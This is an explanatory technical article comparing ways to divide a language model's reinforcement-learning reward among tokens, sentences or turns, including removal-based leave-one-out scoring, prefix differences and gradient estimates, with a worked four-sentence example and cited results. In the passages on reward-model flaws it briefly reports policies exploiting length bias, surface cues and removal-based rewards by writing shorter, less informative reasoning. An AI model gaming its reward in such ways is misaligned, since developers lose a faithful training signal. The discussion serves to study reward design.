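# Dividing a reward among the parts of a language model's response: occlusion and leave-one-out versus gradient attribution

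## What it means to divide one reward among the parts of a response

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once the model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each response a number (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward normally applies to the response as a whole. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) represents this reward as zero at every token except the last, which receives the entire score.

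Reward attribution divides a response's reward among its parts, which may be tokens, sentences, reasoning steps or conversation turns. Each part's attribution score is its share of the reward or its influence on it. One family of methods removes a part and scores the response again, while the other estimates each part's influence from the scorer's gradients. Using either requires knowing what the reward measures and which other value to compare it with.

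### Where the number comes from

A reward model is a trained network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The most common kind learns from comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer, which converts the model's internal state at the final token into a score r. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which

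P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that the network predicts an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The network computes the score from a single state at the end of the response, so it doesn't produce separate sentence scores that can be read off directly.

A process reward model scores each reasoning step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), after the last token of each step, the network estimates the probability that the step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.16. These probabilities don't show how much each step added to a reward, because a step can be correct and still superfluous. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some researchers also use the name for networks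 that estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) criticises step scores of this kind because they depend on whether later steps succeed, and so can miss the step that contains the error.

A judge is a language model that developers prompt for a verdict. A well-known template, which the textbook reprints, instructs the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore the length and order of the two responses, briefly explain its choice, and then name a winner or a tie. This verdict doesn't measure how much better the winner is. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes judges that write critiques from judges whose verdict comes from the probabilities of possible output tokens, which do provide a graded score. In mathematics, an ordinary program called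 a verifier often scores the response by checking the final answer and returning 1 or 0.

### A response of four sentences

Suppose a policy answers a question in four sentences. S1 gives the answer, S2 repeats it, S3 states a premise and S4 draws a conclusion that needs S3. Let z = 1 for a sentence that is present and z = 0 for one that is absent, and let the reward be

R = 1 + 2·min(1, z1 + z2) + 3·z3·z4.

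The response earns 2 points for stating the answer, whether in S1, S2 or both. It earns 3 more if it includes both the premise and the conclusion of the argument, S3 and S4. The full response scores 6 and the empty one scores 1, so there are 5 points to divide. This total doesn't determine each sentence's share, because the points a sentence adds depend on which others are present. S1 adds 2 points if S2 is absent and nothing if it is present, while S3 adds 3 points if S4 is present and nothing otherwise.

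The dial z simplifies a real reward model, which represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and has no input that turns a sentence on or off. Turning S2 off therefore requires deciding what to put in its place, and a setting such as z = 0.5 doesn't correspond to any text a person could write.

### One advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the scorer gives response i a reward R_i. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage,

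A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and assigns the same A_i to every token of the response. The advantage then multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. As *DRACO* (2026) spells out, a positive value makes the token more likely in its context, a negative value makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone.

Say the policy wrote three other responses to the same prompt, each from some of the same four sentences:

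| Sentences in the response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S3, S4 | 6 | +1.63 |
| S3, S4 | 4 | 0 |
| S1, S3 | 3 | −0.82 |
| S1 | 3 | −0.82 |

In the top row, GRPO gives the tokens of the repetition S2 the same advantage as the tokens of the argument. The reward for the response with a complete argument and no answer equals the group mean, so its 3-point argument gets no reinforcement. In the bottom two rows, GRPO makes S1 less likely, although S1 accounts for 2 of those responses' 3 points.

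A false remark inside a high-scoring response becomes more likely along with everything around it, just as filler does. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a solution sets a problem up correctly but makes a mistake in the last step, and GRPO penalises the good steps together with the bad one. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that this happens when the only reward arrives at the end and is not discounted, because every position then has the same return and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from each. GRPO therefore compares whole responses and cannot distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response.

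*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the advantage as a sum of hidden contributions, one per token. When every token receives the whole advantage, each token's update includes the contributions of all the other tokens, and in a long response their sum can vary far more than the token's own contribution. This variation is noise, which averaging reduces. For example, a filler sentence that appears as often in good responses as in bad ones is pushed up about as often as down, and over many samples the pushes roughly cancel. The main benefit attribution can offer is therefore faster learning from the same number of responses.

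Some evidence suggests that there is less to gain than the argument implies. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared simple methods that use the reward of the full response in every update with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates an advantage for each token with a second learned network. The simplest of these methods beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and they concluded that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. Their explanation is that a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the noise low. Their tasks were dialogue and summarisation, though, and long chains of reasoning give noise more room to build up. (The "leave-one-out" in the name of their method RLOO refers to leaving out a whole response when computing the baseline for that response, which is a different thing from leaving out a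 part of one.)

The update rule allows different tokens to receive different amounts of credit. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a process reward model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. Attribution scores could also be used to calculate each token's advantage.

### Why zero reward has no fixed meaning

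The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap r_A − r_B, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that one can therefore add an arbitrary constant C(x) for each prompt x to any reward model r(x, y), and the result r(x, y) + C(x) will fit the data equally well. A zero or negative reward thus carries no information by itself. The gap does have a unit, since it is the log odds of preference. If the four-sentence response had a Bradley-Terry reward, its 5-point lead over the empty response would mean odds of about 148 to 1 in its favor.

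Developers choose a zero by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers added a constant to the reward so that responses written by their labelers scored 0 on average. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards 0. These choices don't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the group mean, which removes C(x).

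Adding a constant to every score for a prompt can change how an attribution method divides the reward. If we add 10 in the example, the full response scores 16 and the empty one 11. The difference is still 5 points, but a method that divides the full response's score now has 16 points to distribute instead of 6. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reward model's score among tokens, spans or sentences by Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders in which the parts could be added. *SCAR* defines the value of the empty response as 0. In the original example, this raises the total to be divided from 5 points to 6, and the Shapley formula splits the extra point evenly, so each of the four sentences, including S2, gets a quarter of it. After the shift of 10, each sentence would get 2.75 extra points instead of 0.25, although neither the text nor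 any preference has changed.

Every attribution score therefore needs a stated comparison, such as the full response against an empty one, against a copy without S2, or against a copy with neutral words in place of S2. Subtracting one reward score from another for the same prompt cancels C(x). Attribution with a verifier or a process reward model also needs a stated comparison. A score of zero has a meaning in those cases, but a part's share still depends on what replaces it.

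A comparison may not be well-founded even when it is clearly stated. *ResponseRank* (2025) highlights the condition, from the statistics of choice models, that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Annotators normally compare complete responses and rarely see a response beside a copy that lacks, say, the third sentence. The reward model will still score the copy, but its training may have done little to constrain that score.

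### Faithful, right about quality, useful

People may judge an attribution by any of three standards. Attribution scores are faithful if they match what the reward model does when its input changes, which researchers can test by editing responses and scoring them again. They are right about quality if the high-scoring parts are the ones that make the text true, clear or helpful. They are useful for training if a policy trained on them ends up better than one trained on the undivided reward using the same resources.

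When the reward model is mistaken, an attribution that is faithful to it misrepresents the quality of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length bias, the tendency of longer responses to score higher, among the known limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a reward model learns surface cues that predict the chosen response in its training data. If a padded sentence raises the score, a faithful method must give it credit. Or suppose that premise S3 is false and the reward model still gives the argument 3 points. An attribution that credits S3 is then faithful to the reward model but wrong about the text. Training on that attribution could teach the policy the false premise more efficiently than GRPO would.

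A way of dividing the reward can also be useful when no one has shown that it reflects how much each part influenced the score. Chan and colleagues distribute the reward according to attention weights, the numbers in the reward model's last layer that determine how much each token feeds into the final state. They report faster and more stable training, and they argue that a policy that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one. That argument would hold for arbitrary weights, so it doesn't support the idea that attention weights track influence. Cao and colleagues object that attention weights cannot be negative and so cannot show that a sentence lowered the score.

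A large influence does not have to mean a large training weight. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measures how sensitive the outcome is to each token and gives the more sensitive tokens smaller weights. The advantage of the whole response still sets the direction of the update.

Singh and colleagues provide the clearest case of accurate credit that did not improve results. Using a verifier on mathematics problems, they cut each solution into six segments and had the policy write four continuations from each cut. They credited each segment with the change in the share of correct continuations across it, rather than attributing a reward model's score. The credit did well on a demanding check of the part of its update that no reweighting of whole responses could produce. That part had a cosine of 0.84 with an independent reference estimate of the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect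 agreement and 0 is none. In a test with equal numbers of updates, adding the credit with a low weight made no difference to accuracy beyond a margin of 3 percentage points. Adding it with a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, even though the direction stayed close to the reference throughout.

Under a second training recipe, on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the credit did lead plain GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates. But it was 14.3 points behind after equal numbers of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind after equal training time. The continuations used 91% of the tokens, leaving enough for only 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO. Removal and gradient methods generate no continuations, but they also use computation that could have gone into more updates.

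## Scoring the response again with a part removed

The most direct way to estimate how much a part of a response contributed to its reward is to remove it, score the response again and see how far the reward falls. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus tested an image classifier in a similar way in 2014. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the classifier gave to the correct label at each position. Where the probability fell, the square was covering something the classifier relied on. This technique became known as occlusion. In 2016 Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky applied the same idea to text by erasing words and recording the change in the log-probability of the correct label. With a reward model, the reward replaces that probability.

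### The procedure

1. Divide the response into parts, such as sentences, reasoning steps, turns or single tokens.
2. Decide what will stand where the removed part stood, and keep to that choice for every part.
3. Score the full response and each altered copy with the same reward model and the same prompt.
4. Subtract. With x for the prompt and y for the response, the leave-one-out score of part i is R(x, y) − R(x, y without part i).
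5. Read the sign. A positive score means that the response did better with the part than without it, and a negative score means that it did worse. A score near zero means that removing this part alone changed little.

Suppose the prompt in the four-sentence example is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the response is "No, 91 is not prime" (S1), "The answer is no" (S2), "91 equals 7 times 13" (S3), "So it has a divisor other than 1 and itself" (S4). The table gives each sentence's leave-one-out score and its prefix difference, which is the score of the response cut off just after that sentence minus the score of the response cut off just before it.

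| Sentence | Reward without it | Leave-one-out score | Reward of the response up to and including it | Prefix difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| S2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| S3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to 6, although the full response scores only 5 points more than an empty one. Removing either S3 or S4 breaks the argument and loses all 3 of its points, so each sentence gets a score of 3. S1 and S2 each get 0 because removing one doesn't lower the reward while the other remains, a problem discussed in a later section. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one sentence, but the scores don't divide the 5 points among the sentences.

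Prefix differences do add up to 5, since each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. They give S1 all the credit for the answer because S1 came first. The premise S3 gets no credit because it raised the score only once S4 was added.

This method also requires a scorer that takes the removed part into account. A verifier that checks only the final answer still returns 1 for a correct solution when a reasoning step is removed, so every reasoning step gets a leave-one-out score of 0 and the line with the answer gets 1.

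### What takes the part's place

Removing S3 can mean several things, and each leads to a different comparison.

| What the scorer sees in place of S3 | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The response against the same text with the sentence gone |
| A padding or mask token | The same, but with a marker where the sentence stood |
| A neutral sentence, such as "This question comes up often" | What S3 says against a sentence that adds nothing |
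| A sentence that another model finds plausible there | This sentence against what the surrounding text leads one to expect |
| A sentence that the policy writes afresh | The policy's choice against its usual choices at that point |
| Nothing, with S4 cut off as well | How the score changed when S3 arrived |

Deletion is easiest, but it leaves the text reading "The answer is no. So it has a divisor other than 1 and itself", where the "So" no longer follows from anything. A mask token keeps the gap visible, but most models that write from left to right were never trained with one, so it isn't a neutral blank for them. A neutral sentence keeps the text readable and its length roughly constant, which helps when the reward model scores long responses higher. However, someone has to write a sentence that has little effect on the score.

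A fluent replacement can undo the removal. If the model that fills the gap left by S3 is given S4, it may well write "91 is divisible by 7". This restores the premise, so the score for S3 drops to about zero even though the argument depends on it.

Another method keeps the sentence in the text but blocks it inside the network. *EXCISE* (2026) does this with language models answering multiple-choice medical questions. It blocks one sentence in every layer and attention head, and measures how much the gap between the two leading answers shrinks. In one case, the model wrote that a patient's parrot was a misleading detail, then used it as a clue and chose the wrong answer. When the sentence about the parrot was blocked, the model answered correctly. The same method would work on a reward model, but it requires access to the model's internals.

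These operations can give different results. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, trained models to predict the choices of simulated players in a gambling game, then altered the record of past winnings in the input. For a small transformer, deleting the winnings raised the prediction error by 0.220, while replacing them with another player's raised it by 0.094. For a fine-tuned Llama model, replacement raised the error more than deletion did (0.206 against 0.152). Even the exact rule that generated the players' choices lost about twice as much accuracy when the winnings were replaced with another player's as when they were replaced with a constant (2.060 against 1.043). None of these were reward models, but the experiment shows why a leave-one-out score means little unless it comes with a description of how the part was removed.

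### What the policy would have written instead

Deletion answers a question about the text, namely what this response would score without the sentence. Training raises a different question, because the policy doesn't choose between writing S3 and leaving a hole. It chooses between S3 and the other sentences it might have written there. The matching score is

R(x, y) − average of R(x, y with part i replaced by a fresh sample from the policy).

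Suppose that S4 stays in place and that, when S3 is resampled, the policy still states the premise in some wording four times out of five. Resampling S3 then lowers the reward by 3 points one time in five, or by 0.6 on average, whereas deleting S3 lowers it by 3. The response depends heavily on the premise, but S3 is only slightly better than the policy's average replacement for it.

One can keep the later sentences fixed, as here, or let the policy write a new ending after each replacement. A new ending shows what the replacement would have led to, but requires generating far more text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, did this for teams of language-model agents that pass messages. They replaced one message with alternatives from the same agent and let the rest of the team finish the task each time. The value of a message was its average final reward minus that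 of the alternatives. With four continuations per alternative, the ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference that used 16 continuations, and two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A network trained to predict the same values reached a correlation of 0.29.

They also proved a result about substituting an empty message, which takes less computation. The agents downstream then read something the sender would almost never have written, and the final reward partly reflects how they respond to it. More runs don't reduce the resulting error. It is the same for every message the sender might have sent at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it makes comparisons between different points in the run unreliable. Attribution within a response relies on such comparisons. The theorem covers runs that continue after the substitution,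 so it doesn't directly apply to rescoring a fixed text, though a similar offset seems likely there.

### Scoring the response as it grows

Prefix differences became a training signal in the work of Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*. A reward model's linear layer normally converts only the internal state at the final token into a score. RED applies the layer to the state at every token. A single run then gives a score for every prefix, and token t receives

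r_t = R(x, y up to token t) − R(x, y up to token t − 1).

The token rewards add up to R(x, y) minus the score of the prompt with no response. That score depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response is best. RED can also mix the token rewards with the usual reward at the end of the response. In a test on question answering, the average reward rose as the mix moved towards token rewards alone.

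Li and colleagues trained three base models on a question-answering dataset and a summarisation dataset. The table compares PPO using the ordinary reward with PPO using RED. The last two columns show the trained model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses when GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, with RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, with RED |
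|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward rose in all six cases. GPT-4's margin rose clearly in three and barely moved in the others, so the policy improved more consistently on the reward than in GPT-4's judgement. Chan and colleagues' attention weights, tested on the same questions with LLaMA, did worse than plain PPO, with a reward of −0.428. A third task used separate models for helpfulness and harm, with mixed results. In one configuration based on RLOO, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.326 to 2.270, while the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

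One of their checks makes it doubtful that accurate credit produced the gains. They added random noise to every token's reward, about as large as the spread of the rewards within the response, and adjusted the last token to keep the total the same. Training still beat the undivided reward. They present this as robustness, which seems to come from how the rewards are summed. Many algorithms weight a token by the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Without discounting, that sum is R(x, y) minus the score of the prefix just before the token. The prefix score doesn't depend on the token, so it works as a baseline. A baseline can reduce or increase the noise in the updates, depending on how good it is, but it doesn't change their average direction. In the example the sums are 5, 3, 3 and 3, and the repetition S2 still gets as much as the argument. If an algorithm weighted each token by r_t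 alone, bad prefix scores could change the average direction of the updates.

The prefix scores may be unreliable because the reward model was trained on complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may give partial ones arbitrary scores, since the loss constrains only the scores of full responses. *TreeBoN* (2024) used one such model to score responses to 100 prompts after each sentence and called the partial scores "chaotic and not accurate". In one response, one sentence raised the score by 3.70 and another lowered it by 2.66. Some responses that scored low partway through scored very high once complete.

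*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), by contrast, reports that partial and final scores on 50 prompts had a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. So the theorem's worst case isn't typical, at least for that reward model. These correlations are weaker evidence about the differences between prefix scores, however. A longer prefix shares more of its text with the full response, which raises the correlation regardless of the model. Two neighbouring prefix scores can also both correlate well with the final score even when the small difference between them is mostly error.

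A reward model can also learn to score partial responses. *A Critical Look* trains on prefixes that carry the full response's label, so every prefix of a preferred response counts as preferred. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains partial and full scores to agree, uses a second reward model as a check, and gives less weight to short prefixes, which provide little evidence. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) aims for prefix scores that forecast the final score. For a question about the capital of Italy, its model gave the answer "Rome" the highest final reward. The score for "It is Rome" dipped at first, then jumped at the last word. Adding a correct phrase about the Eternal City lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be accurate.

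Forecasting the final reward gives the premise in the example some credit. Suppose that after writing S1 and S2, the policy completes the argument half the time, so the expected final reward is 4.5. After it writes S3, it completes the argument 80% of the time, and the expected reward rises to 5.4. S3 then gets 0.9 of credit and S4 gets 0.6. These numbers depend on how the policy tends to continue the text as well as on the text itself, and they change as the policy learns.

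### Removing a search turn afterwards

A forecast helps with scoring parts whose value appears late, and so does waiting until the end. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) compared prefix differences with leave-one-out scores in training a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions after searching Wikipedia up to three times. If the first search finds a film's director and the second finds the director's birthplace, the first may do little to improve the answer at the time.

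After the policy has finished searching, LOTAPO replaces one whole turn (the search request and the passages it returned) with a fixed placeholder that marks a deletion, and keeps every other turn. The score is the resulting change in the average log-probability that the current policy gives to the tokens of the known correct answer. It therefore measures how much the turn supports that answer, without using a reward model. LOTAPO leaves out the policy's own final answer because it would give the answer away during scoring.

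LOTAPO then divides the scores by their typical size across the group of attempts at the same question, compresses extreme values, and standardises the result within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. Standardising subtracts the group mean, which can reverse a score's sign. For example, a turn that scores −0.1 in a group averaging −0.4 comes out positive, so training would encourage it even though it made the correct answer less likely. To prevent this, a gate sets the result to zero whenever its sign differs from that of the original score. LOTAPO multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the GRPO advantage of the tokens the policy wrote in that turn.

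The natural rival is IGPO, a method that uses the same kind of answer probability but credits each turn with the change at the moment it arrives. Average accuracy across seven question sets was:

| Credit for a turn | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix difference (IGPO) | 0.273 | 0.282 |
| Leave-one-out score (LOTAPO) | 0.285 | 0.326 |

The best method that used only the final outcome reached 0.263. Most of LOTAPO's lead over IGPO depends on the gate. Without it, leave-one-out scored 0.012 higher than IGPO on average but lower on two of the seven sets, barely on one (0.470 against 0.472) and clearly on the other (0.200 against 0.252). The comparison favors leave-one-out, but it also shows that the processing after attribution can matter more than the choice of attribution method.

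A drawback of keeping the later turns is that they include searches the policy wrote only because of what the removed turn had found. If the second request names the director, for example, removing the first turn takes little away. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their score depends on the surrounding context and doesn't model interactions between turns. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) computes both kinds of score on records of agents' actions and treats them as complementary, since one measures the effect of introducing a part and the other of removing it.

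### Lost content or odd text

A reward model's training data seldom includes responses with a gap or a placeholder in the middle, so the score may drop because the text looks unusual rather than because the removed content mattered.

Researchers encountered this problem before reward models were common. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input and found that models often kept their prediction, with high confidence, even when the remaining words made no sense to people. One question-answering model still gave its original answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, proposed removing the mismatch by training the model on inputs with most of their tokens taken out. This made the models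 much more robust to altered inputs. The remedy is awkward for a reward model already in use, because the attribution then describes the retrained model rather than the original.

In one condition of Xie's gambling experiment, the simulated players ignored their winnings completely, so deleting the winnings removed no information relevant to their choices. The transformer's prediction error still rose by 0.257, slightly more than when the winnings fully determined the choices. Deletion also shifts all the later tokens to new positions, which may explain the increase.

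*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that cutting the question short barely changed reward models' scores for solutions, while incomplete reasoning steps changed the solutions' ranking substantially. A reward model that depends so heavily on a complete chain of steps may penalise almost any missing step, including one the solution doesn't need.

A leave-one-out score is correct by construction as a description of what the reward model does with the altered text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page from a course on interpreting neural networks, accordingly calls removal the ground truth for checking other methods, though it lists unnatural inputs as its weakness. Using the score to measure what the part contributed to the original text also requires assuming that the drop came from the missing content rather than from the unnatural input.

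The error matters more once a policy trains on the scores. *CRoS* (2026) examined rewards computed by removing reasoning steps and measuring the effect on the final answer. These rewards are meant to make the answer depend on the reasoning, but models trained on them tended to write shorter reasoning with less useful information. *CRoS* concludes that such rewards may teach a model to exploit the loss of content itself.

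One remedy is to use replacements that look natural. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) does this to find which words in a text lead a language model to its next word. It replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps, and records the drop in the probability of the original next word. The replaced tokens gain importance in proportion to the drop, and the others lose importance. The method repeats this with new random sets until the least important 70% of the tokens can be replaced and the original next word is still among the model's top three predictions.

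Zhao and Shan report that their method produced more faithful scores than seven others, including integrated gradients, across six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Two other sources of replacement tokens performed poorly, which again shows that the results depend heavily on the removal operation. Zhao and Shan did not test reward models, and their method would need changes to work on them. Its update formula is designed for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but rewards have no upper or lower limit. Its final scores are also all positive, so they cannot show that a sentence lowered the reward.

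Another way to address this is to average over several replacements. The merits and faults of a single substitute sentence affect the comparison, and averaging over ten substitutes reduces the influence of each one. But averaging doesn't remove effects that all the substitutes share. If all ten fit badly before S4, the bias remains, just as more runs don't fix the problem of the empty message in Chen and colleagues' proof.

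Removing larger parts also helps, because deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, while deleting a word often doesn't. In the example, removing S1 and S2 together lowers the score by 2 points, and removing S3 and S4 together lowers it by 3. These drops add up to the right total, and neither removal leaves a stray "So". However, the scores are coarser and no longer separate the answer from its repetition.

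### When the same text gets two scores

A small difference between scores may be due to rounding, because scoring the same text twice can give different numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on which other texts are in the batch and on whether the system recomputes a prefix or reuses stored results.

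Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how feeding text back into a model affects a related kind of credit. He cut solutions to grade-school mathematics problems at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided and replaced its first choice with its second. He then compared how often sampled continuations of each version reached the correct answer. He ran each comparison three times, twice resuming from the model's stored internal state and once feeding the text in again as a new prompt, as published methods do.

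The two identical runs disagreed about the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) in 9% to 23% of the cases where at least one run found an effect. Feeding the text in again raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a small value, and reversals between positive and negative made up at most 6.2%. The errors also seemed to average out to about zero, so they largely don't affect a mean over many tokens. They do affect lists of the most important tokens. The lists from stored states and from fresh prompts shared 34% to 90% of their combined tokens, depending on the model and settings. When Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all disagreement disappeared.

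These rates don't apply to reward models. Sampling amplifies rounding errors because one different token can change the rest of the continuation, but a reward model computes its score without sampling. The log-probability of the first token after the cut is a closer guide for reward models. In nine cases out of ten, it differed by less than 0.004 between identical runs, and by less than 0.05 when the model processed the text afresh. Xie found a shift of up to 0.095 in the log-probability of a choice that came before any of the deleted material. The shift vanished when he added filler at the end to keep every input the same length.

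Errors of that size would not obscure a leave-one-out score of 3 points for a sentence, but they may obscure the scores for single tokens in a long response, since many of those are close to zero. Matteson recommends using software that adds numbers in a fixed order, or else repeating the run to see how much the estimates vary when nothing has changed. For a reward model, repeating the run means scoring the unaltered response several times in different batches. Any leave-one-out score smaller than the spread of those results is indistinguishable from zero.

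## Estimating the effect of each part from gradients

Computing leave-one-out scores for a 500-token response by removal means scoring 500 altered copies. Gradient methods estimate all 500 scores from the original response alone. After the reward model computes its score, software works backwards through the calculation, using the chain rule to find how fast the reward would change if each number in each token's embedding changed slightly. The rates for one token form a vector called its input gradient. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

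### From a removal to a slope

Take one token of the response and leave the others alone. Let e be its embedding, n the embedding of the null token that replaces it, and g its input gradient. If R(e) stands for the reward as a function of this one embedding, the leave-one-out score is R(e) − R(n). A Taylor expansion expresses the reward after the replacement through quantities measured before it:

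R(n) = R(e) − g·(e − n) + ½(e − n)ᵀH(e − n) − …

The dot product g·(e − n) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the reward, or how the slope itself changes as the embedding moves. Rearranging gives

R(e) − R(n) = g·(e − n) − ½(e − n)ᵀH(e − n) + …

Gradient times difference is only the first-order term, g·(e − n). The next term, which the estimate omits, is half the squared step times the curvature. For a single dial z that goes from 1 to 0, the step has size 1, so the estimate is the slope R′(1) and the omitted term is ½R″(1). Halving the step cuts the omitted term to a quarter, so the estimate is accurate for small enough steps. But replacing one word with another is a step of fixed size, which may be too large for the estimate to be accurate.

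In the four-sentence example, the estimate is exact. While S4 is present, the reward rises in a straight line as the dial for S3 goes from 0 to 1, so the slope of 3 equals the 3 points lost when S3 is removed. The same holds for S4. While S2 is present, turning the dial for S1 does not change the reward, so the slope for S1 is 0, and the slope for S2 is 0 for the same reason. The gradient therefore gives the four sentences 0, 0, 3 and 3, the same scores as leave-one-out, and has the same faults.

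A sentence's score is the sum of gradient times difference over its tokens. This sum estimates the effect of replacing all of those tokens with null tokens at once, not the effect of deleting the sentence. Deletion moves every later token to a new position, but the gradient is computed with positions fixed.

The gradient g doesn't depend on the replacement, so a single backward pass gives an estimate for every possible replacement. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to approximate what each token in the vocabulary would have scored at a given position. If e is the chosen token's embedding and n is the average embedding over the vocabulary, weighted by the policy's probability of writing each token, then g·(e − n) estimates how much better the chosen token was than the policy's usual choice there. Resampling makes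 the same comparison, but it requires generating text.

### Gradient norm, embedding and difference

Several published scores combine a token's embedding and its input gradient in different ways. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, and a token has the embedding (3, 1) and the input gradient (1, −2).

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(1² + 2²) | 2.24 |
| Gradient times embedding | 1·3 − 2·1 | 1 |
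| Gradient times difference, null token (1, 2) | 1·2 − 2·(−1) | 4 |
| Gradient times difference, null token (4, 1) | 1·(−1) − 2·0 | −1 |

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. Bau Lab's course notes list scores of this kind as saliency. The norm measures how fast the reward could rise if the token's embedding moved slightly in the best direction, whether or not any real word lies in that direction. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the reward. A token can also have a large norm but no first-order effect, if the difference between its embedding and the null token's is at right angles to the gradient.

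Gradient times embedding makes an implicit comparison, because it is gradient times difference with a vector of zeros as the null token. It estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. The choice of null token can change the score substantially. In the last two rows of the table, the token and its gradient are the same, but changing the null token moves the score from 4 to −1.

### Where the slope misleads

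Gradient estimates can be far off even when a response has only one part and so no interactions. Suppose the reward for a part with dial z is R = 5·σ(6z − 3), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward is 0.237 without the part and 4.763 with it, so removing the part lowers the reward by 4.53 points. But the curve has nearly levelled off at z = 1, where its slope is only 1.36, so the gradient estimate misses 70% of the effect. This problem is called saturation. It arises when a part is stronger than it needs to be, so that weakening it slightly barely changes the reward but removing it lowers the reward substantially.

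The estimate can also be too large, as when R = 5·σ(12z − 12). The reward is 2.5 with the part and almost 0 without it, so removing the part lowers the reward by about 2.5. But the curve is steepest at z = 1, where its slope is 15. The estimate is therefore 15, which is six times the true effect and three times the reward's upper limit of 5.

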